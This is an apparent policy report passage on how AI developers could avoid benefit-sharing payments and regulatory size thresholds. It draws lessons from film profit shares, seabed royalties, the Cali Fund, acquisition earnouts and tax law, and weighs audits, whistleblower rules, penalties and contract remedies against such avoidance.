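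Goldberg's *The Net Profits Puzzle* argues that a successful film fails to show a net profit only when a star like Murphy receives a share of the gross. In its hypothetical example, the film would make a net profit of $13m without the star, and a 19% share of that would be worth about $2.5m. *One Sided World*, by Neville Johnson and Douglas Johnson, is more critical of the deductions used to calculate net profit, and cites an estimate that fewer than 5% of productions ever reach profit. That estimate doesn't refute Goldberg's claim about successful films, because many of the unprofitable productions presumably never earned much.

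If Goldberg is right, a benefit-sharing contract has to guard against later deals as well as padded costs. Suppose Firm A promises a public fund 10% of its profit, then raises money from an investor in return for 20% of its revenue. The investor receives $4bn a year, Firm A's profit falls from $4bn to zero, and the fund gets nothing. The contract could prevent this by adding any later revenue share back to profit before the fund's 10% is calculated.

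Film studios began granting shares of gross revenue within a few years of the first sound films. In 1930 John Barrymore got 10% of his films' revenue from the first dollar, while Al Jolson got a percentage only above a fixed amount, according to the accounting firm GHJ's summary of Weinstein's *Profit-Sharing Contracts in Hollywood* (1998). Studios have mostly given shares of gross to people they badly needed. A government that controls building permits or electricity supply might be able to insist on a share of an AI developer's gross, but a charity asking for a voluntary promise probably could not.

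### Royalties and the seabed

Governments that own minerals usually ask for a royalty, a payment based on the amount or value of what a company extracts. The government receives money from the first sale, and the company cannot reduce the payment by inflating its costs. But a royalty can close a profitable mine by turning its profit into a loss. A mine that sells $100m of metal at a cost of $95m can afford a 3% royalty but not a 6% one. A share of profit would never close the mine, so some countries combine a low royalty with a profit share.

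The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, has debated the choice for more than a decade. In a discussion paper, the Authority (2022) noted that several stakeholders favoured combining the two. Four companies with interests in seabed exploration, NORI, TOML, UKSR and GSR (2023), preferred a royalty alone, with a variable rate and two stages.

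In an economic model that the International Seabed Authority describes in a separate brief, the second stage would begin after about five years, because by then a miner should have recovered its costs. If the rules tied the switch to each miner's own costs, miners could delay it by overstating those costs, which is the problem that a royalty avoids. Suppose a miner invests $2bn and earns $400m a year after running costs, so that it breaks even at the end of year five. If it can claim another $400m of investment, it stays in the first stage for a sixth year. With sales of $1bn that year and a royalty rate that rises from 2% to 6% in the second stage, the delay saves it $40m. Switching on a fixed date, or after a fixed number of tonnes, would remove the incentive to overstate costs.

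A royalty on value also requires an accurate price. In the 1990s, whistleblowers accused oil companies of calculating royalties for oil from American federal land using prices below what the oil was worth, and companies paid hundreds of millions of dollars to settle. Norway's government avoids much of this problem by setting official prices for crude oil, which companies must use for tax even when they sell to an affiliate. A regulator could similarly value AI services by multiplying the amount a developer supplies by the developer's published price. Large customers often pay less than the published price, so the rule would need an allowance for genuine discounts.

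Seabed miners also pay tax to the country that sponsors them, and some countries charge very little. The *Equalization Measure Briefing Note* (2023) discusses an additional payment to deal with this. One version would top up what a miner pays to a target rate. If the target were 25%, the note's example, a miner that paid its sponsor 5% would owe the authority the other 20% and would gain nothing by choosing that sponsor.

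A company can also profit from a mine without producing anything by selling its rights, and it would owe no royalty because it has sold no metal. Negotiators have therefore considered taking a share of the gain when rights change hands. The four companies oppose such a charge on exploration rights, and IGF's *System Of Payment For The Exploitation Of Mineral Resources In The Area* (2026), by an intergovernmental mining forum, compares the idea with practice on land. Similarly, the founders of an AI laboratory with no sales could sell it for $10bn, and neither a profit share nor a revenue royalty would collect anything from them.

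The International Seabed Authority has still not settled its benefit-sharing rules. Legal experts quoted in *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing* argue that it cannot lawfully approve mining until it does. The Windfall Clause's designers hoped that firms would sign while enormous profits still seemed unlikely, but seabed companies already expect to pay and bargain accordingly. AI developers would probably now bargain the same way.

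### The Cali Fund

At a UN biodiversity conference in 2024, governments created the Cali Fund and asked companies that profit from digital genetic data, such as DNA sequences in public databases, to pay into it to help protect nature. The fund's list of relevant industries includes AI services that use such data.

Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), a company should contribute if its three-year averages exceed two of three thresholds: $20m in assets, $50m in sales and $5m in profit. The suggested contribution is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue, and the company can choose between them, according to an official guide from the Convention.

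If Firm A were covered, it would owe $40m on its profit or $20m on its revenue, and would pay the $20m. If it then moved $3bn of profit to an affiliate that didn't contribute, it could switch to the profit measure and pay $10m. Under the Cali Fund's rule, a company needs to lower only one of the two measures, and it will pick the easier one. A company that makes a loss can choose the profit measure and pay nothing. Pakistan's tax instead charges companies whichever amount is larger.

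*From global biodiversity commitments to local action* (Makowska-Curran, 2026) estimated the effect from the accounts of 21,690 eligible companies in 100 countries, excluding the United States because it is not a party to the convention. If every company paid the smaller of its profit-based and revenue-based amounts, the fund would raise $3.6bn a year. Basing the contribution on profit alone or revenue alone would raise roughly twice as much. The two amounts are equal at a profit margin of 10%, and the median company's margin was 6.6%, so most companies would pay the profit-based amount, or nothing if they made no profit.

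The size thresholds matter much less. Doubling all three would exempt 43.5% of the companies but cost the fund only 7.4% of its money. A company with $50m in sales would owe at most $50,000, so it has little reason to shrink and the fund would lose little if it did.

Makowska-Curran's central estimate for voluntary participation was $929m a year. At the end of 2025, the fund had $1,000 from one contributor, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). By October 2026 it had collected $7,085 from three companies, and two others had pledged $3,571, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

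Juliette Landry, of the French think tank IDDRI, told the news agency AFP that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. The drug industry's international federation blamed the fund's design, which it said overlaps with existing law and doesn't fit how companies use the data. Both explanations are plausible, and Landry thinks it is too early to call the fund a failure. Because companies can decline to pay, they have no need to manipulate their accounts, so the fund's income so far is not evidence for or against either measure.

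Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that governments met again in October 2026 and approved all the major texts. A draft decision from the Convention on Biological Diversity kept the suggested rates and left a study of the rates and thresholds for a later meeting.

### Milestone payments

A milestone payment falls due when a particular event happens, such as a regulator approving a product. Buyers and sellers of companies often use one when they disagree about a company's prospects. The buyer pays less at first and more later if the seller turns out to be right. In the meantime, the buyer runs the company and can influence whether the event happens.

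The healthcare company Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, which made surgical robots, in April 2019. It paid $3.4bn in cash, according to Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, and promised up to $2.35bn more if the robots reached certain milestones. The robots reached none of the milestones, according to Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026). J&J had made Auris's main robot compete with one of J&J's own projects, and later combined the two.

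The former shareholders sued, and in 2024 a Delaware court awarded them more than $1bn. It found that J&J had broken its promise to make commercially reasonable efforts and had used fraud to win their agreement to the deal. The state's supreme court upheld most of this ruling in January 2026. It reversed the part about the first milestone, which accounted for about $300m of the award, according to Weinstein, Richter and Epstein in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*. The contract required one kind of regulatory clearance, but the regulator had insisted on another, and the judges refused to rewrite the contract to cover it.

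The final judgment was about $811m, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the shareholders. This was about a third of the maximum, and the shareholders had waited almost seven years for it.

A single missed date can also cancel a milestone payment. When the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it promised Celgene's shareholders another $6.4bn if regulators approved three drugs, all by set deadlines. Two of the deadlines fell on 31 December 2020 and the third on 31 March 2021. One of the drugs due in December, a cancer therapy called liso-cel, won approval on 5 February 2021, five weeks late, so the company owed nothing.

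BioPharma Dive reported that regulators had found problems at two of the factories Bristol Myers planned to use. The shareholders' side alleged in a lawsuit that the company had deliberately been slow to submit information and prepare its factories for inspection, according to Claims Journal's *Bristol Myers Beats $6.4 Billion Lawsuit Over Delayed Cancer Drug* (2024). A judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2024. In December 2025 he ruled that the company must face claims, including one that it had acted in bad faith by removing the payment rights from the stock exchange, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit* (2025). The ruling did not establish that Bristol Myers had delayed anything.

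Whatever the reason for the delay, the deadline was a very large notch. A payment that fell by 2% of its full value for each week of delay would have been $5.76bn after five weeks. Each further week would have saved the company only $128m and cost it a week's sales.

A developer could promise a public fund a milestone payment of $1bn when one of its models reaches some level of ability, then avoid paying by testing the model lightly or stopping just short of that level. Contracts for company sales usually deal with this by requiring reasonable efforts to reach the milestone. Under such a requirement, an AI developer would have to pursue a possibly dangerous ability, and the fund could sue it for being cautious. A milestone based on something that has already happened outside the laboratory, such as total payments to shareholders, would avoid this problem.

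### Owning part of the firm

A shareholder has a claim on a share of whatever a firm pays out in future, so a public fund with shares in Firm A would not need to prove how much profit the firm made this year. If Firm A wrote off its chips faster, its cash and prospects would not change, so investors who read the accounts carefully should value it the same. If Firm A reinvests all its profit, the fund can sell some shares instead of waiting for dividends.

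In *A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock* (2022), the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman propose a way for governments to acquire such shares. Listed companies and large private ones headquartered in G20 countries would pay 0.2% of the value of their stock each year. They could pay in new shares to preserve their cash. The stock was worth about $90tn, so the tax would raise about $180bn a year. Investors valued Anthropic at $965bn in May 2026. At that valuation, its bill would be about $1.9bn, even if it reported a loss.

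Paying in shares also avoids most arguments about valuation. Nobody can be sure what a private laboratory is worth, but it can hand over 0.2% of its shares without settling that question. Officials would still have to decide which private companies were large enough to pay, and a company near that threshold could try to arrange a low valuation.

Sam Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) proposed a much higher rate. Each year, companies above a certain size would give shares worth 2.5% of their market value to an American Equity Fund, which would distribute money and shares to every adult. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, but leaves open how to finance it.

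If a fund receives a fraction *t* of a company's shares every year and never sells, then after *n* years it owns

1 − (1 − *t*)^*n*

After ten years, the government would hold a 2% stake at Saez and Zucman's rate and a 22% stake at Altman's. A government with a stake that size would lose money whenever its regulator delayed a model, which is a good reason to keep the fund separate from the regulator.

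### How a stake can shrink

Suppose a fund owns 100 million of Firm A's 1 billion shares, the founders own the rest, and each share is worth $100. If Firm A sells 250 million new shares to outsiders at $100 each, the fund's stake falls from 10% to 8%. This is called dilution, and it costs the fund nothing here because Firm A now has another $25bn and the fund's shares are still worth $10bn.

The fund loses if the founders buy the new shares for $60 each. Firm A then raises only $15bn, each share is worth $92, and the fund's stake is worth $9.2bn. The founders lose $7.2bn on their old shares but gain $8bn on the new ones, a net gain of $0.8bn at the fund's expense. The fund could protect itself with a right to buy its proportion of any new shares at the same price, but using that right here would cost $1.5bn in cash. A fund without that much money could instead insist that insiders pay no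 less than independent investors.

AI developers also dilute their owners by paying staff in stock. If new shares for staff make up 3% of the total each year, a 10% stake shrinks to 7.4% in ten years. The fund gets something in return, since the staff make the company more valuable. A yearly tax in shares would top the stake up, but only to a point. If staff receive a fraction *d* each year, the fund's share levels off at

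*t* / (1 − (1 − *t*)(1 − *d*))

At a tax of 0.2% and staff grants of 3%, that is about 6%, however long the tax lasts.

A company can also reduce the value of the fund's shares without changing how many it holds. Suppose Firm A, worth $100bn, creates a special class of shares with a right to the first $60bn of any payout, and gives them to its founders. The fund still has 10% of the ordinary shares, but they are now worth $4bn instead of $10bn. Banning shares with priority would be impractical because start-ups often issue them, usually to investors who pay for them. If the fund instead held 10% of every class, including new ones, its stake would still be worth $10bn.

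Voting rights matter more for protecting the fund's stake than for its income. The founders of Google and Facebook kept control by holding shares with ten votes each. A public fund might reasonably give up ordinary votes so that politicians don't run the company, but it would then need a veto over new share classes and over sales to insiders.

Such sales are the greatest danger. If Firm A sold a model worth $41bn to its founders' private company for $1bn, the fund would lose $4bn. Shareholders can challenge such a deal in court, but in 2025 Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, made these deals easier to defend. The fund would be safer if it held the same shares as pension funds and other outside investors, because they would lose money in the same proportion and so have their own reason to sue.

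Founders can do similar damage without selling anything, by building the next model at another company. In 2024 Tesla shareholders sued the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, alleging that he had diverted AI staff and chips to xAI, a separate company he had founded. Musk said Tesla had nowhere to use the chips at the time. A court would struggle to decide which company owned a new idea, and AI models lose value so quickly that the old company might be worth little by the time the court ruled.

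The US government prepared for one kind of asset removal when it took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025. It also received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip-manufacturing business. An AI fund could ask for a similar right to buy more shares in a developer if its models and data centres leave the company, at a price low enough to discourage the developer from moving them out.

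A fund that owned part of every large company would lose less when assets moved between them. However, if the founders moved to a new company, the fund would have to build its stake again from zero through the yearly tax. After ten years at Altman's rate of 2.5% a year, the fund would own 22% of the old company, but it would own only 2.5% of the new one a year after the tax first applied to it. To make up the difference, a successor rule would have to give the fund another 20% of the new company on the day the researchers and models arrived.

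## Combining measures and enforcing them

The top tier of the July FRONTIER Act has a joint trigger, which applies only if every measure is above its threshold. Firm A could therefore leave the tier by relabelling $1.5bn of its development spending as product support, even though its revenue would still be at least four times the tier's minimum. An alternative trigger applies if any one measure is above its threshold.

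### Both measures or either

A firm can escape a joint trigger by lowering whichever measure is cheapest to lower, but to escape an alternative trigger it has to lower all of them. If getting the first measure below its threshold costs *c*₁ and the second costs *c*₂, the cost of escape is

joint trigger: min(*c*₁, *c*₂)

alternative trigger: *c*₁ + *c*₂

The relabelling might cost Firm A $2m in legal and accounting fees. To bring its revenue down to $5bn, it would have to give up at least $15bn of sales, which would cost it $3bn at its 20% profit margin. Avoiding the requirement to hire a verifier would therefore cost $2m under the July bill. Under a hypothetical version in which either measure alone triggers the requirement, it would cost just over $3bn, which no firm would pay.

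The sum is too high if one move lowers both measures. For example, if Firm A spun off its laboratory to unaffiliated owners, it could lose some of its revenue and most of its development spending at once. An alternative trigger therefore still needs a good affiliate rule.

Alternative triggers also cover more firms by mistake. To be covered, the bill also requires a developer to have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and every developer in this table has done so.

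| Developer | Revenue over three years | Development spending over three years | July bill (both measures) | Invented version (either measure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | At least $20bn | $11bn | Top tier | Top tier |
| Firm A after relabelling | At least $20bn | $9.5bn | Lower tier | Top tier |
| Research laboratory | None | $12bn | Basic duties only | Top tier |
| Supermarket chain with one model | $90bn | $0.2bn | Basic duties only | Top tier |

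The July bill does not cover the laboratory. The invented version does, but it also requires the supermarket chain to hire a licensed verifier for a single model. The July bill's omission is probably the more serious error.

Suppose each measure alone misses 10% of dangerous developers and wrongly covers 10% of harmless ones, and the two measures' errors are unrelated. A joint trigger, which requires a developer to meet both measures, would miss 19% of the dangerous developers and wrongly cover 1% of the harmless ones. An alternative trigger, which requires only one, would miss 1% and wrongly cover 19%. Real errors overlap because firms with high revenue tend to spend more, so the difference between the two triggers would be smaller.

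Drafters can avoid the worst mistakes by keeping the compute test compulsory, as Anthropic's June proposal does. If meeting any one of the tests were enough, a supermarket chain that had never trained a model would need a verifier. But a rich developer could avoid a compulsory compute test by keeping every model just below the threshold. A rule that applied to firms meeting any two of the three measures would cover that developer through its revenue and spending.

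### Separate triggers and small firms

Casper and colleagues recommend separate triggers for cost and compute, partly because a developer can trade one for the other by switching between machine-written and human-written training data.

SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would have covered models that both took 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100m to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. At the chip prices in earlier examples, a developer that used machine-written data could do 1.1×10²⁶ operations for about $92m and stay below the cost threshold. Another could do 0.9×10²⁶ operations for $75m, pay $50m for human writing, and stay below the compute threshold. A law that applied to models meeting either condition would cover both developers.

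Casper and colleagues also want each measure to serve as a backup for the other. For example, a developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much computing the model used to produce them, but it has an invoice showing what it paid. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such accounting is a burden and that sending sensitive information to a regulator creates a security risk.

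Wider triggers could burden firms that pose little danger. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature says it wants to track the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It adds that such companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need another law. Governor Gavin Newsom put more weight on that danger when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that small, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the largest ones and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public false confidence.

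Concern for small firms is a good reason to set thresholds high, but a weaker reason to make triggers joint. A start-up with $20m in revenue and $50m in development spending would stay out of the top tier whether the trigger required a firm to exceed both thresholds or just one. The only additional firms a joint trigger exempts are large by one measure but not the other, and these are not small firms if they include a laboratory that spends $12bn.

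Officials could also correct mistakes case by case. When the European Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk, it can consider compute along with the model's estimated cost, its test results, or whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. The Commission could therefore cover the laboratory and leave out the supermarket chain. But this makes it harder for developers to be sure in advance which rules they face.

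### When a firm wants the number to be high

A firm is less likely to understate a measure if it wants someone else to see a high figure. Suppose a benefit-sharing scheme takes 10% of Firm A's profit. Hiding $1bn of profit would save the firm $100m, but if investors value it at 25 times its profit and believe the lower figure, its market value would fall by $25bn.

Some firms have paid tax on profits they invented. Chicago Booth's *How Much Are Nonexistent Earnings Worth?* describes a study of 27 firms that corrected their accounts after the US securities regulator accused them of fraud between 1996 and 2002. The accounting researchers Merle Erickson, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew compared the tax in each firm's original accounts with the tax in the corrected ones. The firms had overstated their earnings by about $3.36bn and paid an estimated $320m in tax on the overstated amount. Material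 Sciences, for example, overstated its profit by $5.6m in one year and paid nearly $2.2m in extra tax.

Most of the invented profits came from invented sales. One firm shipped empty boxes to an employee's address and sent invoices to a customer that did not exist. Paying tax on the invented profits helped hide the fraud, because a firm that reported a profit to investors but not to the tax authority would have had to explain the difference. Managers could sell their shares at the inflated price.

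If managers will pay tax to make profits look higher, they should be reluctant to understate profits to avoid a benefit-sharing payment. But these 27 firms came from a group of 140 accused of fraud, so they are hardly typical. They also paid little more than a quarter of the full tax on their $3.36bn of false earnings, which would have been about $1.18bn at the 35% federal rate. Some firms could use past losses to cancel the tax, and others could leave the false profit off their tax returns, for example by attributing it to a subsidiary in a low-tax country.

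The protection fails when a firm can show its two audiences different numbers, such as operating profit for a benefit-sharing fund and adjusted profit for investors. It also fails when the number has no second audience. Investors, for example, have little use for a spending total that a developer calculates only for the FRONTIER Act. It can also fail when owners want profit to look low, such as founders who plan to buy out the other shareholders cheaply.

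Pressure from investors to report revenue honestly protects an alternative trigger much more than a joint one. Firm A would not hide three-quarters of its revenue from its shareholders, so an alternative trigger that included revenue would still cover it even if its spending figure were unreliable. Under a joint trigger, Firm A could escape coverage by understating its spending while reporting its revenue honestly.

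### Checking the figures

The July FRONTIER Act requires yearly audits only for developers that already count as large. The U.S. House of Representatives text gives auditors access to records and staff, and bars developers from tying auditors' pay to the result. But a developer that understates its spending to stay below $1bn never has to hire an auditor, so no auditor checks the claim that exempts it.

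A better rule would require every developer that passes the compute threshold, whatever its size, to file its revenue, development spending and operation counts each year. Casper and colleagues' itemised reports would suit this rule because an auditor could sample the most borderline entries, such as Firm A's $1.5bn of product support. A small developer would have fewer entries, so its report should cost less.

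When California's technology department reviews SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers the law covers. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. But the law's ban on false statements applies to statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with safety frameworks, and does not mention a developer's size.

Employees may know about gaming before any auditor does. SB 53 gives special protection to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. An accountant who relabels development spending would not usually qualify for the special protections, and an amendment removed contractors from them. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower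 law, which protects people who report suspected violations. The July FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers.

Whistleblowers are more useful against misreporting than against lawful gaming. An engineer could reveal an instruction to stop at 0.99×10²⁶ operations, but if the law allows a developer to stop there for any reason, the instruction wouldn't prove that the developer broke the law.

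### Arrangements with no other purpose

Tax law deals with this problem through anti-avoidance rules, which let an authority disregard a transaction whose only real purpose is to reduce tax. In the United States, a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax and the taxpayer has a substantial non-tax purpose for it. A similar rule for AI triggers could let an authority treat a contract for cheap computing and a contract for cheap shares as one deal if neither made commercial sense alone.

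The rule would be less effective against distillation, because a developer nearly always has a commercial reason for it. A stricter version could apply whenever avoiding the duty was the main purpose, but a developer with two good reasons for a decision would have to guess how a court would rank them. Letting developers ask the regulator for a ruling before they act would help.

The July FRONTIER Act includes strong anti-avoidance rules in its section on emergency orders, which let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on the model's outputs. The bill has no comparable rules for its size thresholds.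 If drafters extended the emergency-order rules to the thresholds, a developer's past spending would still count after it moved its staff and models to a new company, and its distilled models would have the same status as the model they were distilled from.

Contracts can include a duty of good faith for the same purpose. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, which analyzes the Windfall Clause under English law, recommends stating the agreement's purpose at the start and including both general and specific duties of good faith. Lower English courts now read such duties as requiring the parties to be faithful to their common purpose, which could stop a developer from moving its most valuable model to another company in its group. But the Court of Appeal has read one such duty very narrowly, so the paper also recommends banning particular actions outright.

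### Making evasion cost more than it saves

A firm that cares only about money will break a rule if the saving is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the saving is *G* and the chance is *p*, the penalty *F* deters the firm only when

*F* > *G* / *p*

Suppose a developer's duties cost $20m a year and it has a one in ten chance of paying a penalty for ignoring them. The penalty has to exceed $200m. The maximum fines vary enormously:

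| Violation | Maximum fine | Cost of one violation lasting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer breaks SB 53 | $1m per violation | $1m |
| Large developer fails to register under the FRONTIER Act | $10,000 a day | $3.65m |
| Developer breaks the FRONTIER Act's transparency or verification rules | $1m per violation per day | $365m |
| Developer breaks a FRONTIER Act emergency order | $10m per violation per day | $3.65bn |

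The last figure assumes the government keeps renewing the order, because each final order lapses after 90 days. People who wilfully break such an order can also go to prison for up to ten years.

A $365m fine is enough to deter a developer from skipping duties that cost $20m if the chance of paying it is above 5.5%. SB 53's fine is too small even if the state catches every violation. If a developer ignored the whole law and a court counted a missing framework, four missing quarterly summaries and two incomplete model reports as separate violations, the fines would still total only $7m. Bad publicity and lost customers might deter a well-known company more than the fine.

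SB 53's revenue threshold also determines who can be fined. The section on civil penalties applies only to large frontier developers, so a developer with revenue of $499m faces no fine under that section for failing to report a critical safety incident. A company that falsely claims revenue of $499m remains liable, but only the attorney general can sue for the fine, and they would first have to discover that the claim was false.

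SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, or 30% for a repeat offence, if a violation led to serious harm or an imminent danger to the public. Firm A's newest model used about $100m of computing at the earlier prices, so the maximum fines would have been $10m and $30m. Such fines grow with the size of the project, but a firm that used distillation to stay small would also reduce its fine.

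For benefit-sharing, the penalty can be based on the amount withheld. If Firm A hides $1bn of profit from a scheme that takes 10%, it keeps $100m. With a one in four chance of discovery, hiding the profit loses money on average only if the firm has to pay more than $400m when caught, made up of the $100m it owed and over $300m in penalties. If it only had to repay the $100m, it would still gain on average by hiding the profit.

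Penalties of this size would be unfair to a firm that made an honest mistake about an unclear definition. American tax law sets the penalty for using a transaction without economic substance at 20% of the unpaid tax if the taxpayer disclosed the relevant facts, and 40% if it did not. A developer could similarly pay a small penalty, or none, if it had told the regulator how it classified the disputed $1.5bn.

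Larger fines could also fund rewards for whistleblowers. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects in cases where penalties exceed $1m. Under the same rule, an employee would receive nothing from a single SB 53 fine, and an employee with valuable shares in the developer could lose a lot of money by reporting a violation.

### A search for loopholes paid for by the windfall

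Under the Windfall Clause, a signatory with a yearly profit of $11tn would owe about $1.97tn, assuming world output of $120tn. It would gain by spending anything less than that to escape the payment. If the people who drafted the clause had spent $10m on legal work, the firm could spend nearly 200,000 times as much on finding a flaw and still gain from avoiding a single year's payment. The drafters also have to finish before anyone knows what the firm will look like or whether the windfall will happen.

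Very unequal legal fights happen, but not on this scale. In the McLibel case, McDonald's reportedly spent millions suing two activists who had about £30,000 for their defence, a ratio of hundreds to one. The activists lost, although the judge upheld some of their criticisms. The European Court of Human Rights later held that the lack of legal aid had made the trial unfair.

The main reply is that legal spending has diminishing returns. Once a firm has hired the best lawyers and examined every document, another billion dollars will probably not change a judge's mind. This argument is persuasive for court cases, but less so for other ways of escaping the contract. A firm with a trillion dollars at stake could rebuild its corporate structure in another country or lobby for a law that cancelled the contract, and more money might keep helping with both.

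The other side might also have money for a lawsuit. A fund with a good claim to $1.97tn could sell 1% of the claim to investors, which would raise about $2bn for lawyers even at a tenth of face value. Governments might help, especially if they expected some of the money. The contract could also make the firm pay the legal costs of anyone who successfully enforced it. These options work best with one or a few recipients, because millions of people each owed a small sum would struggle to organise a lawsuit.

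Competition law could provide an unexpected loophole. If many developers signed the clause and urged their rivals to do the same, the British competition authority might decide that they were agreeing to compete less, since each would have less money for research. The agreements would then be void. *England & Wales & Windfalls* considers this unlikely, but a developer facing a trillion-dollar payment would have a strong incentive to argue for it. The paper recommends asking the authority for its opinion in advance.

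### What a court could order

Even if the drafters leave no loophole, a developer might break the contract and accept the consequences. *England & Wales & Windfalls* lists the lack of valuable remedies among the clause's most serious problems, because damages would probably be too low and courts often could not order the developer to keep its promise.

A laboratory that has signed the clause could sell its best model to a company that has not, shortly before the laboratory's profits take off. English courts normally award damages that put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract, so a court would have to estimate the lost windfall before it had happened. A judge who saw a one in 100 chance of a $500bn payment might award $5bn, while one who thought the payment too speculative would award nothing. The laboratory could compare these sums with the sale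 price and decide that breaking the contract was worth it.

A court can instead order specific performance, which makes a party do what it promised. English courts generally refuse this if money would be an adequate remedy, if the other side gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would force the developer to break a contract with an innocent third party. The last exception matters most here because, when a developer breaks its promise by making a sale, the buyer becomes that third party.

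The problem is much smaller once the developer has made the profit and still has it. The recipient can then sue for a fixed sum that is already due, and the judge doesn't have to predict the future. The main danger is a breach before the windfall, when the claim still seems far-fetched.

Drafters could refer the valuation to a panel of experts, though the developer would want sceptics on it. They could require a very large payment for any breach, but English courts strike out penalties that are out of all proportion to the interest they protect. A duty to give notice before selling or licensing important technology seems more useful, because the recipient could ask a court to stop the deal before it closed. A promise of shares would be easier to enforce than a promise of profit, because courts regard some private companies' shares as having no substitute and are more willing to order a developer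 to hand them over.
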